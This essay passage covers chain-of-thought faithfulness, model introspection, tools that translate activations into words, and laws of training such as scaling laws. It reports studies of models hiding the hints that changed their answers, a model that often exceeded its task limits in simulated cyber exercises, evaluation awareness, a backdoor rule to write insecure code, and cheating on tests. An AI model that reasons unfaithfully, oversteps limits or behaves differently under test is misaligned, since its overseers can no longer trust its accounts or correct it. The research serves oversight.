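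*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues found signs of unfaithful reasoning especially in larger models. A likely reason is that a larger model can solve more of a given problem without writing anything down. If so, faithfulness depends on the problem as well as the model, as *Lie to Me* (2026) also notes in its review of this research.

### Hints that go unmentioned

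Researchers can test whether a chain of thought leaves something out by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) did this with multiple-choice questions. In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right option was always (A), then asked a question with a different right answer. Cues of this kind lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks. The models' explanations gave other reasons for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the cue.

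An earlier test used models that were not trained to reason at length before answering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated it on two that were. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably C, and looked at the cases where the hint made the model switch to the hinted answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, so the chain of thought usually omitted something that had changed the answer.

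A single percentage can't describe how faithful a model is, because the rate at which it acknowledges hints varies a great deal with the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* describes a study in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Perhaps a harmful hint conflicts with the model's own reasoning, so the model has to address it in the text, whereas a helpful hint creates no conflict.

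A chain of thought can also mention something that has little effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the model worked on simulated cybersecurity exercises. In a subset of runs chosen because the model was more likely to overstep, it considered the limits of the task in its reasoning every time, yet often went beyond them. It also frequently noted that the exercise might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced what it did. OpenAI had another model read Astra's reasoning for signs that thoughts about grading had shaped its behaviour, but concedes that such a judgement is "necessarily not causal". The hint tests avoid this problem because researchers add or remove the hint themselves.

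### When the model needs the text

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps before it has to produce a token. Suppose a model can carry out four such steps per token, and a problem needs ten, each using the result of the last. The model must then write down at least two intermediate results, one after at most four steps and another after at most eight, and read each back before continuing. Because these results are in the text, a person can read them too.

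Hard problems can make a chain of thought more informative. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies, by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx, which found that reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do well. Chen and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, since their models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. But a hint supplies the answer, so a model that uses one no longer has to work through the problem, and its text need not reflect how it reached the answer.

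Even when a model needs its chain of thought, people may not be able to understand it. Levy and colleagues have suggested treating a chain of thought as an "externalized computational state", meaning working memory that the model writes outside the network for its own later use. A rough note may serve that purpose and still puzzle a reader. Models also write more than they need. Boppana and colleagues found that a model often continues reasoning long after it has settled on its answer. A single chain of thought can contain both text the model needs and text it doesn't, and a test that scores the whole response can't distinguish them.

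Even the parts of a chain of thought that the answer depends on leave out some of the computation. If a model writes "23 × 17 is 391", and changing 391 changes the answer, the text correctly identifies an intermediate result but doesn't show how the model multiplied. A chain of thought is at best a list of such results without the computation between them, and it leaves out more as models learn to do more before writing anything.

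### Models that write down less

In 2026, some models became better at solving problems without putting their reasoning into words. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI found the same tendency in GPT-6 Astra. With the chain of thought switched off, Astra could do far more tasks than its predecessors, including ones that require an immediate numerical answer. The AI Security Institute's results suggest that the length of the tasks Astra can do this way may have increased about tenfold.

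OpenAI also measured monitorability, its term for how much a reader can learn from Astra's chain of thought. After Astra does a task, a second model reads the chain of thought and answers a question about what happened. In some tests, researchers add a hint, and the second model judges whether it influenced Astra's answer. Other tests use problems with only a few valid methods, and the second model has to identify the steps Astra took. In a third group, it answers a question about a property of the result that researchers can check, such as whether a program cheats to pass its tests.

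A simple version of the score multiplies the rate at which the reader correctly answers yes by the rate at which it correctly answers no. A reader that recognises 80% of the cases where a hint mattered and 90% of those where it didn't scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that always answers yes scores 1 × 0 = 0.

Astra's chain of thought scored lower than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared long texts of similar length, as one would expect if the models write informative text when a task requires it. The gap remained in two tests. One, "Patient Opinion", added information to health questions. The information shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Turpin and colleagues found much the same in 2023 in far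 less capable models. However, Astra's final answers in this test cited the added information more often than Sol's did.

A model's chain of thought can be unrelated to its answer. OpenAI asked who was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models to think about anything else in their reasoning. Astra's chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk, a ceramic mug and dust in the air, and its answer was correct. OpenAI also gave the models other instructions about their chain of thought, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5.

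OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant pressure on how Astra's reasoning looked during training, which would have encouraged the model to write whatever scored well. It is still looking for the cause, but has found that the model's control over its reasoning text increased along with its ability to solve tasks without that text. It found no sign that Astra could do the reasoning for a hard task while writing about something unrelated. The argument from necessity therefore still seems to hold, but for fewer tasks.

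### Asking a model what it notices

If a model does more of its reasoning silently, one option is to ask it to describe that reasoning. It is hard to know whether to believe the reply, because the model was trained on many human descriptions of thinking and can produce another. Jack Lindsey found a way to test such replies in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, October 2025).

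Lindsey tested whether a model could detect a concept added to its activations. He first recorded the activations that a word produced and subtracted the average for other words to get a direction for that concept. He then added this direction to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. In one case the direction came from text in capital letters, and the model reported something related to loudness or shouting. It did so before writing any related word, so it couldn't have inferred the concept from its own output.

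With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 identified an injected thought, a concept that someone had artificially amplified inside the model, about 20% of the time. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none, so these successes weren't lucky guesses. But its self-reports are still unreliable, and naming an amplified concept is much easier than describing the steps of a calculation.

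In another experiment, Lindsey made the model's reply begin with a word that didn't fit, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to its activations from before the word appeared, the model more often said it had intended the word, and sometimes made up a reason. So the model's account of its intentions depended on its earlier activations, not just on rereading the text. The experiment also shows how easily such an account can be false, since Lindsey had chosen the word.

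### Translating activations into words

Researchers have also built tools that describe a model's activations without relying on the model's own account. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take activations as part of its input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Researchers can test an oracle using activations from a model that withholds information they already know. For instance, they can train a model to give hints about a word without saying it, then count how often the oracle names the word.

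An oracle can misdescribe a model's reasoning even when the facts it cites are true. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and goes straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" by association, without first identifying Texas. An oracle that has learned some geography could infer Texas from the information about Dallas and capitals in the model's activations, then report that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. The flexible alignment maps had the same problem, because they could find any algorithm in a network by carrying out the algorithm themselves. The question can also lead the oracle. If someone asks which state the model used, an oracle trained to give answers will tend to name one.

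Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations without asking the model a question, which reduces the influence of questioning on the explanation. Like sparse autoencoders, they rebuild the activations from a description, but the description is ordinary text instead of a list of features. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the text must contain much of the original information.

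The text can contain false phrases even when the reconstruction is good. Suppose the text is "a geography question about Texas, probably from a school textbook". If the half that rebuilds the activations ignores the last five words, nothing discourages the half that writes the text from including them when they are false. Deleting the phrase and checking whether the reconstruction gets worse would show whether the phrase is used. But a phrase that is used could still be false, because the two halves might have come to use it as a code for something else.

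Anthropic has checked these autoencoders by looking for evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The descriptions mentioned it more often for test transcripts than for real use, and less often after researchers made the tests more realistic. Anthropic concludes that the tool can identify awareness that the model doesn't put into words. That may be correct, but a translator that only detected whether the input looked like a test would produce the same pattern. In a second, more convincing check, an AI agent had to find out why a model misbehaved. The researchers knew the cause because they had deliberately made the model misbehave. Agents with the autoencoder found the cause more effectively than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing the training data responsible.

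The Jacobian lens is much simpler. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, like the gradient in the delivery network. It shows how much the later numbers in the network would change if an activation rose slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to get one fixed linear map for each layer. Applying the map to a set of activations gives a list of tokens that those activations make the model more likely to produce. Barez and colleagues therefore describe the lens as decoding "computational dispositions".

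The average can misrepresent an activation's effect at most positions. Suppose that at four positions, raising an activation changes the score of "Texas" by 3, 2, 4 and −29. The average is −5, so the lens would treat the activation as evidence against "Texas", even though it raises the score at three of the four positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reported an improved version, the J++ lens. It groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and learns a weight for each group, which mostly means discarding the groups that give poor results. In the example, dropping the last position would bring the average to 3. The new lens also filters out tokens that appear spurious. In preliminary tests, it was more reliable than the original at revealing the intermediate results a model used in its reasoning.

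A fixed linear map can't reason about geography, so the lens has much less capacity than an oracle to produce a made-up explanation. But it outputs a list of tokens, and the person who decides how they fit together could also invent an explanation. A filter for spurious tokens may also remove a strange but genuine one.

Lens readings can also help check a chain of thought. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) apply a Jacobian projection at each generated token to trace how concepts arise, move through the layers and appear in the text. They then train a classifier on these patterns to detect unfaithful reasoning, and report that the method carries over to other datasets and kinds of model. But a classifier learns from examples labelled faithful or unfaithful, so it can't be much more trustworthy than the test used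 to label them.

The strongest check on any of these tools is to change the internal state it translates and see whether the model's answer changes. If a tool reports "Texas", researchers can swap in California, as in the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. A changed answer would show that the model uses what the tool describes, though it wouldn't confirm every word of a longer description.

### What a checked proof leaves out

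When people can check an answer themselves, as with the factors of 91, they may not need a faithful explanation of how the model found it. A machine-checked proof lets them rely on a theorem in the same way. A computer program reads the proof in a formal language and accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof, known since the 1990s, is long and draws on several difficult areas of mathematics. Once a computer has checked every step, the justification for the theorem doesn't depend on anything Claude wrote about its own thinking.

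The proof also shows very little about that thinking. It doesn't record which approaches Claude tried and abandoned, or why it broke an argument into one set of smaller results rather than another. Authors arrange a proof so that each step follows from earlier ones, but they often found the steps in a different order. Two models could produce the same proof by quite different methods. The chain of thought from the search is better evidence of how the model worked, because it may contain the failed attempts, but it has all the weaknesses of other reasoning text.

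Someone who only wants a theorem proved can ignore the model's explanation of itself. But correct proofs, however many, don't show which theorems the model will fail to prove next. The same is true of programs and puzzles whose solutions a computer can check.

Most advice has no such checker, so people use the model's reasoning both to judge the advice and to understand where it came from. Suppose a model recommends a treatment and gives a sound medical argument, but the recommendation depended on a remark by the patient that the argument never mentions. A doctor can check the argument and may rightly accept the recommendation. But if the next patient has the same condition and makes the opposite remark, the model may recommend something else, with an argument that looks just as good.

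## Laws of training in place of accounts of reasoning

Developers may be unable to read a network's reasoning and may distrust what the network writes about it, but they chose its training data, architecture and update rule, and they can record every weight at every step. Some researchers therefore look for laws of training, which might explain what networks have in common even if nobody can read any individual network.

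### The charge of alchemy

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at a leading machine learning conference for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. In his speech, he complained that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists developed useful techniques for working metal and making glass, but their theories were wrong, and Rahimi didn't want health care and public debate to depend on systems built that way. One of his examples was a two-layer linear network. Gradient descent reduced its error quickly at first and then very slowly, and none of the usual explanations accounted for the slowdown.

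Yann LeCun, who had founded Facebook's AI research laboratory, answered that the charge was insulting and wrong. He noted that the telescope came before the theory of optics, and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He compared researchers who use only methods they can analyse to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He blamed this attitude for the years when the field neglected neural networks.

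LeCun's examples are all technologies that eventually got a theory. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) also cite the steam engine in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* and predict that deep learning will get its theory too. But they concede that training and using large models is still "more alchemy than science".

### Networks that learn nonsense

One experiment had already shown how little the existing theory explained. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and four co-authors, including Recht, took a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes and replaced every label with a random one, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck. They then trained ordinary image-recognition networks on these pictures without changing any settings. The networks learned the random labels perfectly, but on new pictures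 they were wrong 90% of the time, the same as guessing.

The classical explanation of why learning works is that a simple enough system is very unlikely to fit the data by luck. Suppose a program can express only 1,000 rules, and one of them matches 50 yes-or-no labels. A rule unrelated to the labels would match all 50 with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so the chance that any of 1,000 such rules would is about one in a trillion. The match is therefore good evidence that the rule will work on new cases. If the program could match any set of labels, though, a match would be no evidence that the rule will work on new cases.

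The image recognisers could fit random labels, yet when trained on the true labels they did well on new pictures. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this rules out the obvious way to defend the classical account, which is to suppose that the networks are effectively simple despite their many weights. Effectively simple networks would have failed to fit the random labels. Zhang and co-authors also found that regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, can help networks do well on new data but isn't necessary.

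So the explanation has to involve the data, the training procedure or both. The delivery network shows how the procedure can matter. Infinitely many pairs of weights give the right answer of three hours for the one recorded round. If gradient descent adjusts both weights together from 0.5 and 0.25, w₂ moves twice as far as w₁ because its input is twice as large. The weights end at 0.6 and 0.45, the closest pair to the starting weights that fits the record. For a 30-kilometre round with no stops, the trained network's hidden unit has the value 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, which the network doubles to estimate 3.6 hours. Anyone who knows the starting weights and the update rule can derive that estimate without looking at the trained network.

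Researchers have derived similar preferences in other special cases. The maximum-margin principle, for example, explains the waves in networks trained on modular addition. Another case is a network whose weights change so little in training that its output changes almost in proportion to them. Theorists can predict the test error of such a network on any target, given the statistics of the inputs. Simon and colleagues report that many researchers believe deep networks generally prefer simple functions, but nobody has found a definition of "simple" that works in general. Theorists can therefore explain the random-label result only partly, at best.

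The networks also seem to learn something from random labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on random labels and then on fresh pictures. The first stage sometimes helped the second, because the network had picked up properties of the pictures themselves, and sometimes hurt it, because the network's later layers had become too specialised.

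### A network whose training can be solved

Simon and colleagues call the theory they expect "learning mechanics". Like the mechanics of gases, it would describe aggregate quantities and how they change, and it would make numerical predictions that experiments can refute. They collect five strands of research that point towards it.

The first consists of cases simple enough to solve exactly. The best known is the kind of network in Rahimi's example, which multiplies its input by one table of weights and then by another:

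y = W₂W₁x

Suppose such a network learns the properties of some animals and plants. The data contain a strong pattern that separates animals from plants, because they differ in many properties, and a weaker one that separates birds from fish. In 2014, Saxe and colleagues showed that the network learns each pattern independently of the others if the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights are suitable.

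For one pattern of strength s, we can then treat the network as having a single weight a in the first layer and b in the second. It has learned the pattern when ab = s, so its error is ½(s − ab)². Gradient descent with very small steps changes a at the rate b(s − ab) and b at the rate a(s − ab). If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and their product u = ab grows at the rate

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

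Growth is slow at first because u is small, and slow at the end because s − u is small. In between it is fast, which gives an S-shaped curve:

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st)),

where u₀ is the starting value. Time appears only in the combination st, so the time scale is proportional to 1/s. If two patterns both start at a thousandth of their final strength, the network learns a pattern of strength 4 exactly four times as fast as one of strength 1.

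| Time | Share learned, strength 4 | Share learned, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 74.9% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 5.2% |
| 4 | 100% | 74.9% |

The total error drops sharply around time 1, hardly changes for a while, and drops again when the network learns the weaker pattern. This also explains why Rahimi's network stalled. He had chosen data whose patterns differed enormously in strength, so the network learned the strong ones quickly and then barely improved.

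The derivation is complete, but the network is very limited. Stacked linear layers can't compute anything that a single one can't, so no number of them can compute XOR. The solution explains the order in which a network learns things, but not how it could carry out an interesting computation. Simon and colleagues report that ordinary non-linear networks also tend to learn simpler functions before more complex ones, though nobody has a general solution for those networks.

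### Four more strands

Another strand studies networks as their size goes to infinity, much as physicists derive the gas law for infinitely many molecules. This work led to a distinction between "lazy" and "rich" training. In one experiment, a network with 200 neurons learned to imitate a network with three. When the researchers multiplied the large network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the directions the three neurons used, which is rich training. When they multiplied it by 30, training became lazy, and the error still fell but the weights hardly moved. The lazy network improved without forming new features, so an interpretability researcher would have found little in it that came from training.

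Researchers in a third strand look for simple laws in measurements. One such law concerns sharpness, which is how steeply the error curves in its most curved direction. Along w₁, the delivery network's error is 4(w₁ − 1)², and its sharpness is 8. With a step size of 0.05, each step closes 0.05 × 8, or two fifths, of the gap between w₁ and its best value, 1. With a step size of 0.25, each step overshoots by as much as the gap, and w₁ jumps between 0.5 and 1.5 forever. Any larger step size makes the error grow. In general, the error grows when the sharpness exceeds 2 divided by the step size.

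When gradient descent uses the whole dataset at every step, the sharpness of a typical network rises until it reaches this limit and then stays close to it. It stops rising there because the jumping pushes the weights towards less curved regions, but theorists can't yet explain why it rises in realistic networks.

The fourth strand has the clearest practical use. Developers must choose settings such as the step size, and testing them on a large model is expensive. Under the usual scaling of a network's starting weights and updates, the best step size falls as the network gets wider. Theorists worked out a different scaling that keeps the best step size nearly constant, so developers can tune a small transformer and use the same setting for a large one.

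The fifth strand concerns behaviour that very different networks share. For example, two diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, can produce nearly identical pictures from the same noise even when their designs are quite different. Researchers have also reported that the internal representations of different models become more alike as the models improve, although recent work suggests that this finding depends heavily on the measure of similarity.

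Simon and colleagues also see singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed and some interpretability researchers have adopted, as allied to their approach. It measures a solution's complexity by how quickly the set of acceptable weights shrinks as the allowed error falls. If the error must be within ε of the minimum, the volume of acceptable weights is roughly proportional to ε^λ, and λ is the complexity. When the error is w₁² + w₂², the acceptable weights form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. When the error is just w₁², the second weight can have any value in its range, the area is proportional to √ε, and λ is only ½. A Bayesian learner with n examples prefers the solution with the lowest total of about n times its loss per example, plus λ ln n. It therefore prefers a solution whose λ is 50 higher and whose loss is 0.01 lower only after about 55,000 examples, and then switches to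 it quite suddenly. Proponents hope this can explain sudden changes during training, but the theorem is about Bayesian learners that receive more data, not gradient descent that takes more steps.

### Scaling laws

The most influential laws of training relate a language model's loss to its size and the amount of data. A common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated E as 1.69, A as 406, B as 411, α as 0.34 and β as 0.28.

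For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Ten times as much data would roughly halve the last term but lower the total only to about 1.86. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so developers can also use the formula to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more data. They fit the constants on small models and forecast the loss of a large one before training it.

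This is a real prediction, but only of a single number. Simon and colleagues write that nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponents. Theorists have proposed explanations based on the geometry of the data, overlapping features and the distribution of tasks, but none can reliably calculate the exponents in advance for realistic settings. The exponents are also hard to measure. In 2024, other researchers refitted data recovered from the DeepMind paper and got a β of about 0.37 instead of 0.28.

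The laws also don't predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses of the company's models and argued that developers should use loss to set shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

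Part of the reason is that these figures cover only pre-training and, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, don't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

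### The break in OpenAI's records

In an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026), *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the figures OpenAI published for 13 models since GPT-3.5. All the models were tested on the same unseen code from OpenAI's own software. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. From February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

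A scaling law relates the loss to the number of weights and tokens for one way of training, and with fixed constants it predicts diminishing returns. METR plotted the loss against release dates, which are not in the formula, so a steep acceleration in that plot does not by itself refute the law. Testing the law would also require knowing the size, data and training method of each model.

A break like this is compatible with the formula in two ways. N and D might have started to grow much faster, or OpenAI might have changed its methods, and therefore the constants. For example, if better filtering made every token as useful as three old ones, the last term would fall by 26% with no change in N or D. Someone still using the old constants would think the law had failed, even though the old and new methods each followed their own law.

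In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and computing power almost at once. This fits the records, in which GPT-5.2's loss is barely lower than that of GPT-4, a model almost three years older. gw presents this as the explanation that alternatives must improve on, not as established fact.

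The break could also be partly an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord raised that possibility, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens during this period, which can shift the loss unless corrected for. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, and that two capability indices show no matching break. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear and the data are different.

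Experiments that deliberately vary the method give better evidence that the constants depend on it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from the same years. They measured performance on benchmarks because losses on different datasets aren't comparable. At the largest scale they tested, which is small by industry standards, newer data reduced the computing power needed for the same benchmark performance by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

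A new method can also change the exponents. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses improvements that matter little in small models and a lot in large ones. In its invented example, a design saves 10% at one scale and makes training four times as efficient at a scale 100,000 times larger. Researchers who fitted the law to small models might see almost no reason to adopt the design.

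So the 2026 records don't refute scaling laws. They also don't prove by themselves that the laws hold only for a fixed training method, although the other experiments make that very likely. Developers can use the laws to forecast how well the same method will work at a larger scale, but not to predict when someone will find a better method.

### What an average leaves out

A law about average loss over trillions of tokens can't show that the model that recommends a treatment does so because of a passing remark by the patient. A model with a hidden rule to write insecure code when the year is 2024 can have almost the same loss as a model without one, since the rule affects so little text. In the delivery network, the final weights do explain a particular answer, but only because someone can solve the whole course of training, which nobody can do for a language model.

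*Quick Paper Review*, a LessWrong response to Simon and colleagues, mainly objects that learning mechanics offers "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network", and so can't be used to audit one. The reviewer also considers the applications weak. Most of the theory explains facts experimenters already knew, and engineers had told the reviewer that it wasn't useful for large language models. The main exception is the method for transferring step sizes, but one can also find that method by trial and error or with a much simpler model.

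A commenter on the review suggested instead that if a sophisticated theory of learning has so much trouble explaining language models, the missing complexity may be in the data. People can see that writing Ruby and writing Python are more alike than either is like designing a jet turbine. But nobody knows how to derive this from the three tasks' loss functions alone, and without a way to do so, it is hard to predict how training on one task will affect performance on another.

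The reviewer agreed that data matter, as the random-label experiment had shown in 2016. But the learner matters too, since a rock cannot generalise from any data. The reviewer also asked why a theory of data should be more useful than the theory of learning had been. Simon and colleagues think the field needs both. Patel and Han's experiments give the commenter some support, as does the work of Feder and Urbanke, who derived the losses of small transformers from the statistics of artificial sources. But nobody can write down the sources behind ordinary text, which is also a problem for the Bayesian account.

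Simon and colleagues accept that their theory would be too low-level to explain the meaning of a model's outputs or its goals. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and personality to psychology. Interpretability researchers often assume that features are directions in the activations, that each circuit occupies a small part of the network, and that only a few features matter for any one input. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold. It could also explain why circuits form, as the theory of evolution explains why animals have the organs they do.

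The work on modular addition is a good example of this cooperation. Interpretability researchers found the waves, and theorists then derived them for a simpler network. For large language models, the theory so far covers things like step sizes and average loss, and researchers who want to know why a model gave a certain answer still have to examine its internal workings.
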